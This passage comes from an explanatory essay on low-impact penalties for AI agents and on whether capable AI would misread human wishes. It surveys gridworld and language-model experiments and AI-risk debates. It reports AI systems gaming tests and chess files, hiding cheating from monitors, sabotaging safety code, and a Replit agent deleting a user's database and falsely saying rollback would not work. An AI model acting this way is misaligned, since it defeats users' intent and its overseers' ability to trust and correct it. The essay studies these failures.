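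Krakovna and colleagues instead propose *relative reachability*, which is the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum is over all n states x. A burnt kitchen makes many more states unreachable than a broken egg does, so it incurs a larger penalty.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the list of states with a set of other goals. For each of these auxiliary goals i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still expect on that goal if it took action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In the 2019 version, the agent's score is

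R(s, a) − β · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues reason that breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the one its designers meant to give it.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue almost every goal better than if someone had turned it off. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalise this. AUP does, without the model of human preferences that an assistance game needs.

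### Tests in small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced the standard test, which deducts points from a hidden score when a box ends up in a corner or against a wall. The box blocks the agent's way to its goal. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and cannot get it out. The agent can also take a slightly longer route, pushing the box sideways to a place where it can still push it back.

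In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on this task for 10,000 attempts. They scaled the hidden score so that 0 meant the unsafe behaviour and 1 the best possible result. Agents with no penalty scored 0, as did agents with the simple unreachability penalty. That penalty is at its maximum on both routes, because after either push the agent is on the wrong side of the box and cannot restore the starting state. Agents with relative reachability or an attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

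A badly chosen penalty could also be worse than none. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8, but one using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because it took the dish. In the vase simulation, an agent without a penalty scored 0.98, but one using the usual form of relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0 because it put the vase back. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well in all three simulations with the stepwise baseline.

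These results make the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. Designers of a machine to cure cancer would have no hidden score for choosing β, and if they had one, they could use it as the objective.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, with these possible side effects:

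- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on its belt
- stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person

AUP avoided all five with randomly generated auxiliary goals, and in further tests as few as five such goals were enough. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. A version of AUP that counted only losses also disabled the off switch. So did a version that learned by trial and error instead of simulating the future, because it greatly underestimated the delayed effect of avoiding shutdown. The agents that passed every test had a perfect model of their grid and looked nine steps ahead.

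With β above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching it would have ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any of its auxiliary goals, so finishing the task counted as losing every option it had. The reward for finishing was 1 and the scaled penalty was exactly β, so the net reward was 1 − β, which is negative when β is above 1.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar penalty from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may want the machine to do something else afterwards, so the agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete an unknown future task. If it could complete the task in n steps from where it is, and in n′ steps from the inaction baseline, then in a predictable world the task contributes

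min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

where γ is the discount factor. The minimum removes the reason to interfere. A future task that needs the sushi would be impossible by default, so the agent earns nothing by saving the dish for it.

The exact version of this method caused no side effects in any grid where the researchers could run it, while agents rewarded for being able to return to the starting state still pushed the box into the corner. However, the exact method ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes and three coins. A neural network approximation could handle that grid but caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no such reward.

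### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. The environment is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. An agent can disrupt a pattern just by walking past it, and the disruption can spread. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which also used SafeLife, describes how hard it is to define a measure of side effects that suits many settings.

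In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They generated this goal by training a neural network on 100,000 steps of random exploration, so it contained no information about what to protect. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

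| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results are good for a penalty based on so little information, since the agent usually gave up little or no reward. An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, often did less damage but earned less reward. On the task where new cells appeared at random, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

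A penalty that removes between a quarter and three quarters of the damage is much more useful for protecting green cells than for protecting the atmosphere. The researchers also tested their agents on the grids used for training. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

### Language models

The agents in these tests learned from numerical rewards. Many newer agents are language models, which can read a description of a task and write a plan. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on the box task. The description explained how the grid worked but did not mention safety. The short route earned a visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while the detour earned 43 on both.

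Without warnings, the models mostly took the short route, with typical hidden scores of 35 to 38. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference. Gallego then had the models review their attempts and write rules for themselves. When they could see only the reward, one of their rules was never to move away from the goal. When they also received a warning after each dangerous step, they typically found the detour within two rounds of practice. They wrote, for example, that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous.

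A fact about one cell would not help a model in a grid with a different layout. The method also needs someone who can recognise danger, and it lets the model make the dangerous move first, so nobody could use it to teach a machine not to launch missiles. When a tenth of the harmless steps set off false alarms, the typical hidden score fell back to 35.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closer to the original penalties. They adapt AUP by replacing its auxiliary goals with the judgements of other models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all these overseers, of how far each one's rating of the action differs from its rating of a safe default. The weight changes as the system runs:

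βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm from the last action, α is the rate of harm that people will accept, and η sets how fast the weight adjusts. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after harmless ones.

One experiment tested this on text adventure games that come with notes on which choices are unethical. One model rated the available actions, and five weaker models rated each action on matters such as harm and honesty. In one game, the unconstrained player committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15 per cent, violations fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was essentially unchanged at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, violations fell to 6.2 per cent and the reward to 39.5. A player that always took the safest action earned 35. In a separate test on programming tasks, a stronger model was instructed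 to sabotage its work, and weaker models limited how often its flawed code was accepted.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The killing example is an extreme case of this limitation, because the weight would rise only after the missiles had landed. The method also needs a harmless default action. For a cancer machine, the default might be to do nothing, but people would go on dying of the disease.

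### What weight would stop the catastrophes

Overman and Bayati prove that their system always chooses the default once the weight reaches the largest value, over all the other actions, of

(gain in score over the default) / (penalty)

This ratio is also useful for examining the three examples. If doing nothing scores 0 at a distance of 0, a plan with score U and distance D is better than doing nothing only if β is less than U/D.

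In the killing example, the missiles scored 1 and medicines scored 0.5. If distance is the number of people, in billions, whose lives the plan changes, it is 8 for the missiles and perhaps 0.1 for medicines. Medicines then beat the missiles when the weight β is above 0.5/7.9, or about 0.06, and beat doing nothing when β is below 0.5/0.1, or 5. The machine develops medicines at any weight between these limits.

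The range of suitable weights disappears if the measure also counts indirect effects. People who survive cancer take jobs, have children and vote, so a cure might eventually change 5 billion lives. Medicines would then score higher than missiles only if the weight β is above 0.17, and higher than doing nothing only if β is below 0.1, so no weight satisfies both conditions. The machine launches the missiles if β is below 0.125 and does nothing if it is above. In general, a suitable weight exists only if the good plan achieves more per unit of change than the catastrophic one.

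That condition complicates a sensible suggestion by Turner and colleagues, who propose starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. As the weight falls, the agent first acts on the plan with the highest ratio of score to distance. The method works well if that plan is a cure, but if the plan is to launch the missiles, people find out when the agent launches them.

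The tumour-trial example looks easier. Forced trials change 8 billion bodies, whereas about 0.054 billion living people were diagnosed with cancer in the past five years. If forced trials score 1 and slower trials with volunteers score 0.8, any penalty weight between about 0.03 and 15 per billion bodies changed makes the machine use volunteers. The penalty applies to every change, so it covers the tumours even though they are a means rather than a side effect.

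The choice of measure matters more than the weight given to the penalty. A measure that counts only permanent losses has the same weakness as a preference for reversible actions, since it penalises the machine very little for causing tumours that it expects to cure. If a plan's measured side effects are zero, even a very large weight can't block it. These measures also don't directly account for consent.

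In the worked ocean case, x was the share of lost pH restored, y was the share of oxygen kept, and people valued the outcome at x + 3y. Suppose a general penalty counts a change in pH and a loss of oxygen equally. The machine then maximises x − β(x + 1 − y), with these results:

| Weight (β) | pH restored (x) | Oxygen kept (y) | True value (x + 3y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
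| 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Doing nothing is worth 3, so the machine is useful only if the weight is between 0.57 and 1. If people value oxygen 300 times as much as pH, which is more realistic, the weight must be between 0.993 and 1. A penalty that treats oxygen and acidity alike then protects the air only when it is almost strong enough to stop the repair. Penalizing changes in oxygen more heavily would widen the range, but the penalty was meant to work without anyone having to mention oxygen.

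All these calculations assume that the machine can predict the distances. It has to know what would happen if it didn't act, which a perfect model of the grid supplied in the 2018 experiments. It also has to foresee the effects of its plan long after it acts, since Russell's catalyst suffocates people slowly, and its model of the world has to include oxygen. A superintelligence could presumably do all this, so the penalty suits a machine that understands the danger but gives it no weight. The penalty doesn't help if the machine wrongly expects the reaction to stop early.

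### Curing cancer and keeping the death rate constant

A cure for cancer would change hospitals, pensions and the size of the world's population, and a measure based only on the amount of change cannot distinguish these effects from unwanted ones.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes a powerful AI that is asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing. The AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual number of deaths unchanged. By Russell's figure, that would mean killing nine million people a year, or letting them die of something else. Putting the vase back on the conveyor belt cancels the effect of success in the same way, on a smaller scale.

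The article lists other ways to reduce the measured distance. The AI could edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It could spread across other galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to its expected course. It could build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather. If it doesn't control the weather, any action eventually moves every molecule of air, so a measure that counts molecules is already near its maximum, and causing a hurricane on purpose adds almost nothing to it.

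Researchers have tested the stepwise baseline more than any other fix. Once a patient is well, doing nothing leaves the patient well, so the machine has no further reason to undo the cure. But when the machine first releases the cure, it is penalized for the full difference between the future with the cure and the future without it. It could reduce that difference by designing a drug that removes the tumour and then stops the patient's heart on the day the cancer would have killed them. If the machine's objective is only to eliminate cancer, the drug achieves it while hardly changing the death rate.

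The stepwise baseline also prevents some offsetting that people would want. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. A machine that had released Russell's catalyst would likewise have no reason to remove it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the beginning. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but the same kind of baseline made the agent put the rescued vase back. Both actions bring the world nearer to the baseline, and telling which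 is good requires knowing what the vase is worth.

Counting only losses is more promising for medicine. While a patient is alive, the machine can still reach a state in which the patient is dead, but it cannot reverse a death. Killing a patient therefore removes many options, but saving one removes none. If the measure also ignores how long it takes to reach each state, a cure incurs no penalty and the machine has no reason to offset it. In the 2018 vase experiments, this version left the vase safe. However, agents that count only losses disable the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains as well involves a trade-off, because it makes it harder for an agent to produce changes that people want.

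Another fix is to exempt the consequences of success. People want patients to notice that they are well, and they want fewer deaths, so the penalty would not apply to anything that follows from the cure. Arbital objects that this permits too much. A cure might consist of tiny machines that keep copying themselves until they consume the biosphere, and the rule would exempt that destruction too. A rule that exempts only acceptable consequences would again require information about what people value.

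The article considers exempting from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would share. Most cures for cancer would lengthen lives, and few would consume the biosphere. But if someone asks a machine to shut down a nuclear power station, they want it to release as little radiation as possible, even if a typical shutdown releases some.

People could instead approve the main consequences themselves. The machine would list every large effect of its plan in order of size, and its operators would allow the fall in deaths and the rise in population and ask about the rest. This seems the most practical of the proposals, because a penalty too crude for choosing a plan might still be good enough for choosing which effects people should review. The loss of oxygen would probably have been near the top of the list. The approach depends on a measure that covers every large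 effect, and Arbital warns that a machine might influence its operators to approve effects that suit its plan.

In a forum discussion also titled *Low impact*, one participant suggests that a machine could learn to predict which changes people would object to, so nobody would need to list the forbidden ones. Another doubts that such training would work and still allow very ambitious acts, and worries that a powerful machine would find strange exceptions to whatever it had learned.

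Designers could also give the machine the smaller task of only proposing a drug, as in Alexander's sealed cave. Writing down a formula changes very little by itself. But if the penalty counts what people later do with the formula, the machine scores best by proposing a drug that nobody will use. If the penalty excludes later use, it is no higher for the formula of a poison than for the formula of a cure.

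## Whether a capable system would misunderstand the request

Designers use side-effect penalties because they expect a machine not to know, or not to consider, what people would mind. Many critics of the cancer and ocean stories think this expectation is wrong for the machines in those stories. A cancer researcher doesn't need to be told that the patients should survive, and these machines are supposed to be far more intelligent than any researcher.

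### The common-sense objection

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who studies language and the mind, objects to scenarios in which an AI floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its goal is to maximise happiness. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting". People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, he says, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet cause havoc through an elementary misunderstanding. Pinker argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means in context are both part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them.

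The tumour-trial example shows how strong this objection is. Russell's machine reads the entire biomedical literature, and to understand much of it, the machine would have to infer what the writers meant. It would also have read consent forms, codes of research ethics and accounts of doctors who broke them. To give everyone tumours, it would have to evade doctors, police and armies, so it would need to predict what people want and fear. If it could do all that but took "find a cure" as permission to give everyone cancer, it would have misunderstood that one request for no obvious reason.

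In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell goes further. She responds to another of Russell's examples, in which a climate control system told to restore carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell argues that nobody will simply insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. She expects its objectives to develop along with the rest of its intelligence, because it will be embedded in human society and culture. She thinks general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgement, and that these will temper how the machine pursues its objectives.

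Mitchell admits that she can't prove this. She draws on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons do elaborate calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill. By analogy, a thinking machine might not combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. Language models partly support Hofstadter's view, since they often make mistakes when multiplying long numbers unaided. But many can write a short program that gives the exact answer immediately, so a system can have both abilities even if they remain separate.

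*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online argument about Russell's coffee-fetching robot. In it, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook, wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without any safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way of adding them later. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes.

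Russell replied with an example from Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The example also supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. But Facebook had years to do so, whereas the makers of Alexander's machine would have less than an hour after the missiles were launched.

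Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly over how much risk is acceptable. LeCun and his co-author, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of failure would amount to an expected eight million deaths.

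### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Alexander answers the common-sense objection in the *Superintelligence FAQ* by pointing out that people know sexual desire evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, made the same comparison in its technical agenda, in a passage that the researcher Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). The passage includes another cancer example, in which a system steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its makers may have intended it to cure cancer "without doing anything bad". MIRI argues that even if the system were clever enough to work out that intention, its makers would still have to build it to pursue it.

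Pinker accepts part of this reply elsewhere in his essay. He argues that superintelligent robots would have no reason to enslave anyone, because goals are separate from intelligence and "being smart is not the same as wanting something." If so, a machine could also understand exactly what a speaker wants without wanting it too. Pinker can still reply that engineers who build a machine to follow instructions will build it to follow what they mean, but this is a claim about engineers and no longer follows from the nature of intelligence.

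People often understand what someone wants and disregard it. A con artist needs to know what his victims want, and Chester Southam left the word "cancer" out of his explanation to patients in Brooklyn because he knew how they would react to it. Mitchell can answer that such people still have ordinary human values in most of their lives. Her argument depends on whether a machine must hold those values to become generally intelligent, or only know accurately what they are.

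In Russell's versions of the stories, somebody asks the machine for a cure in words, but the machine behaves as if it had received a formula. A machine built to maximise "minus the number of cancer cells" will do so even if it can work out that its programmers wanted healthy patients. A machine that takes requests in English has to turn each sentence into a goal, and if it learned to do this from human conversation, it would be strange for it always to choose the most literal reading. Pinker's objection therefore works well against stories in which a machine misreads a request, but is much weaker against those in which it reads the request correctly and pursues something else.

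Someone might try to write a goal that refers to the machine's own understanding, such as "do what we meant". Rob Bensinger of MIRI considered this in an essay about a genie that knows what people want but does not care. He imagined programmers who write the goals of a simple "seed" program, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. The finished machine would understand the programmers' values perfectly, but they have to write its goals at the start, when nothing in the program understands what "friendly" means. They can only describe some signs of friendliness, and any mistake in that description stays in the machine's goals even after the machine can recognise it.

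Bensinger's argument relies on an order of events in which people fix the goals first and the machine learns to understand them later.

### What language models changed

Language models are built in the reverse order. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and only then to behave in particular ways. By the time developers try to give such a model a goal, it can already discuss what people mean by "cure".

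Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote a well-known essay about a machine that doesn't understand what its user means. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump makes a specified future more likely. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and an explosion hurls her out. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it makes futures in which anyone presses it extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him, so both conditions are met. To rule out such results, a wish would have to include everything the user values, such as the mother's health as well as her distance from the fire.

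Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, made this problem look easier. He distinguished two tasks. The first is to produce a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI care about that function. He agreed that MIRI had always expected the second task to be difficult and had never expected a superintelligence to fail to understand people. But he thought MIRI's writers had also described the first task as difficult. He quoted Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as many people, and anyone could ask it to.

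Barnett's argument depends on people being able to ask a model about human values and get an honest answer. A machine might understand those values but lie about them or stay silent, and then its understanding would be of little use to its makers. GPT-4 gave its judgements when asked. It also usually did what users intended instead of what they literally wrote, so Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at simple tasks like the one in which a magic broom floods a room. He argued that people should now think alignment somewhat easier than before, but he did not claim to have solved it.

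Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes a machine's preferences unlikely to match them by accident. He argued that being able to predict those wishes does not give the machine the same preferences.

Barnett's defenders answered that nobody has to describe human values in full anymore, since a short piece of code can tell the machine to ask GPT-4 what is good. A critic in the same discussion objected that an instruction to dial a random number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that it solves alignment. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a language model inside the machine could read all of its reasoning, while a stranger on the telephone would know little about the decision and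 could not keep up with thousands of questions an hour.

The proposal has a weakness that does not depend on the model's speed. Suppose a planner searches for ways to end cancer and asks a language model to veto the bad ones. If the model wrongly approves a catastrophic plan with probability e, and the planner finds N such plans that score better than any honest cure, the chance that at least one gets through is

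1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

if the errors are independent. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, ten plans give a risk of about 1 per cent, but a thousand plans give about 63 per cent. The planner then carries out a plan that the model misjudged. A judge as good as an ordinary person may therefore be adequate for a machine that proposes a few conventional treatments and inadequate for one that searches through everything possible.

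In the 2019 debate, Zador compared killing people for the sake of coffee to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not natural. Whether a machine would choose such a solution depends on which kind people build. An exhaustive search takes whichever solution scores best, natural or not. A model that learned from human work will tend to propose what people propose, at least until its developers reward it for finding something better.

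In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but he questioned whether powerful systems will care robustly, which includes behaving well in new situations and under strong pressure towards a goal. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that no user could trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters.

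*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* considers the possibility that GPT-4 only predicts human morality or lies about its motives. Barnett finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalised in the natural way, as a person's upbringing might. The sceptics can discount that evidence for the reason Alexander gave, that good behaviour in a weak machine can mislead. Bostrom gave the same warning in *Superintelligence*, but his main reason was that a weak system might behave well as part of a plan to gain power, and few people believe that GPT-4 had such a plan.

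Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody chooses what a system ends up wanting. Natural selection shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people later invented sucralose, a sweetener that provides the taste without the energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training. They predict that a superintelligence with such wants would kill everyone while pursuing them, even though it would understand perfectly that people would object.

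On this account, the wording of the request in the cancer stories hardly matters, because no request would become the machine's goal. The analogy with evolution is open to doubt, because developers can explain what they are selecting for, notice a bad result and start again, none of which natural selection could do. As one of Barnett's defenders pointed out, developers can also read and change every number inside a model, though they understand only a little of what the numbers do.

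### Tests of knowing, saying and doing

Three abilities are easy to confuse in this dispute: knowing what someone wants, saying it correctly when asked, and acting on it when nobody is asking. A system knows what someone wants if it can predict which outcomes that person would accept. Pinker's objection concerns knowing, and Barnett's evidence was mostly about saying, with some about acting. In the stories, the catastrophes happen because the system doesn't act on what the person wants.

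In 2023, programmers began running GPT-4 in a loop with a program called AutoGPT, which lets the model set its own subtasks and check its own progress. Two people in an online discussion wondered whether the model would ever accept a disastrous plan when checking its progress, so they tested it informally. They told GPT-4 that a man called Tom had asked an AI assistant to end cancer and that the assistant had killed all life on Earth. They then asked whether the assistant had satisfied Tom's request.

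One tester collected four answers, all of which condemned the assistant but conceded that it had "technically" or logically ended cancer. When he asked GPT-4 to reduce each answer to yes or no, it gave four noes. The other tester had judged answers mainly by their first sentence, because a crude program might read only the first few words. An answer therefore counted as a yes if it began by conceding that the assistant had technically fulfilled the request, even if it then rejected what the assistant had done.

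A handful of answers to one question proves little, but the test illustrates how a system can act wrongly even when the model inside it judges correctly. The model correctly predicted that Tom would be horrified, but a badly written loop around it could still have recorded the task as complete.

The killing example is also too easy, because Tom would obviously object. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with less obvious constraints. Each request looked simple but left something unsaid, such as a privacy concern or a risk of irreversible damage, which a model could discover by looking around before it acted. The best model handled 48.3 per cent of the tasks correctly. This suggests that models' common sense about what people leave unsaid is still unreliable when they have to find the problem themselves. The result does not show that the models were indifferent,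 because a model that never looked may not have known that anything was wrong.

Cheating gives better evidence about models that do understand what is wanted. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models were gaming its tests. In one task, a model had to make a training program run faster without changing its results. OpenAI's o3 copied the finished model that the program was supposed to produce, and cheated in some way in all 21 attempts at this task. METR detected cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, and in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the difference might arise because the models could see exactly how the research tasks would be scored.

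METR's researchers then asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user had intended. Its answer was no all ten times. This is nearly a direct counterexample to the idea that a system capable of understanding a request will carry it out as meant. The evidence has a gap, however, because the question itself may have prompted o3 to consider something it had ignored while working.

Researchers can partly close that gap by reading what a model writes before it acts. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 with a model they were training to solve programming problems. Its written reasoning sometimes included statements such as "Let's hack", followed by code that made the tests pass without solving the problem. One of Barnett's defenders had predicted a similar benefit two years earlier, arguing that language would let people make machines think out loud. But when Baker and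 colleagues penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

In another study from 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked models to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of games, for example by editing the file that recorded the pieces' positions. In one game, it reasoned that its task was to win against the engine, not necessarily to win fairly. It had noticed the fair reading and set it aside, though its behaviour resembled that of a literal-minded genie. The request was also ambiguous, because somebody who gives a program access to the files and asks it to beat an unbeatable opponent might be asking for a trick.

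*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that ambiguity by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. A solution that followed the description had to fail, so any model that passed had put the tests ahead of the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of tasks. On an easier set, a strict instruction to stop if the tests were wrong cut its cheating from over 85 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the same kind of instruction helped much less on harder tasks. In METR's experiments, o3 still cheated in most attempts at one task when told to use the intended method.

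These results support Alexander and MIRI on the main point because the models broke rules they could state. They also partly support LeCun, because a clearer instruction sometimes worked. The models probably cheated because of their training. Developers reward models for passing tests, and a model that learns to pass by cheating earns the same reward as one that learns to program. But no one was hurt in these experiments, and faking a test result is closer to falsifying a drug trial than to killing the patients. A system might well cheat at a programming task and still refuse to hurt anybody, as people do.

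In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether learning to cheat leads a model to do anything worse. They trained a model on programming tasks in which it learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. They then repeated the training with an added statement that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Since only the added statement was different, a model's understanding of what people want does affect its behaviour, though here the harmful version was the one that understood it was doing something forbidden.

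### What AI researchers think of Russell's argument

Pinker has also appealed to expert opinion, writing in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) that most AI researchers dismiss the existential threat from AI. His book *Enlightenment Now* had included Russell in a list of such researchers, and a critic objected that Russell does worry about badly designed AI. Pinker answered that Russell had also given reasons for optimism and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. These seemed to Pinker like reasons not to have had the fears in the first place.

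AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers about Russell's argument. The surveys quote a passage from his 2014 comment that includes the claim about unconstrained variables. In it, Russell also says that human values are hard to pin down and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. The passage ends with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. AI Impacts then asks, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

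The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738. Both surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and had 2,778 respondents. Not every respondent received every question.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% | 9% |
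| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |

The share of respondents who considered the problem at least moderately important rose from 70 per cent in 2016 to 86 per cent in 2023. The share who chose one of the two strongest answers rose from 39 to 58 per cent between 2016 and 2022, then fell to 54 per cent. These figures do not directly contradict Pinker, because someone can consider a problem important without expecting it to threaten human existence. But they make it hard to claim that specialists regard Russell's argument as a basic confusion.

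The question probably encourages agreement. It presents Russell's case in his own words without a reply from someone like LeCun, and three of its five possible answers are versions of yes. Fewer than a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in each survey, and those who find the subject interesting may have been more willing to answer. The passage also makes several claims, so a respondent who worries about machines acquiring resources would give the same answer as one who worries about forgotten variables.

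Researchers know how often their own systems satisfy an objective but defeat its purpose, so their answers are reasonable evidence that the problem arises in practice. Their answers are less useful for judging whether a superintelligence would understand a request for a cancer cure or act on what it understood, because no researcher has observed one and the survey question does not cover either issue.

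## Harm done by AI agents while pursuing assigned tasks

The models that cheated at chess and programming spoiled the tests but hurt no one outside them. Since July 2025, other AI agents have deleted a user's records, broken into companies' computers and tried to deceive strangers while working on assigned tasks. These cases had real victims, so they are closer to the cancer and ocean stories.

### A deleted database

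In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, recounts that he had spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code, meaning to leave everything as it was. When he came back, it had erased the database. SFist (2025) reports that it had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

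The deletion was a side effect, because it did not help the agent build the app. It also defeated the purpose of the task, since the front end was useless without the data. A mistake explains this case better than a badly chosen objective does.

The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because a language model can write a plausible confession whatever caused its behaviour. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate databases under development from those in live use, improve its rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures reduce the agent's power without changing its objective.

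### The intrusion into Hugging Face

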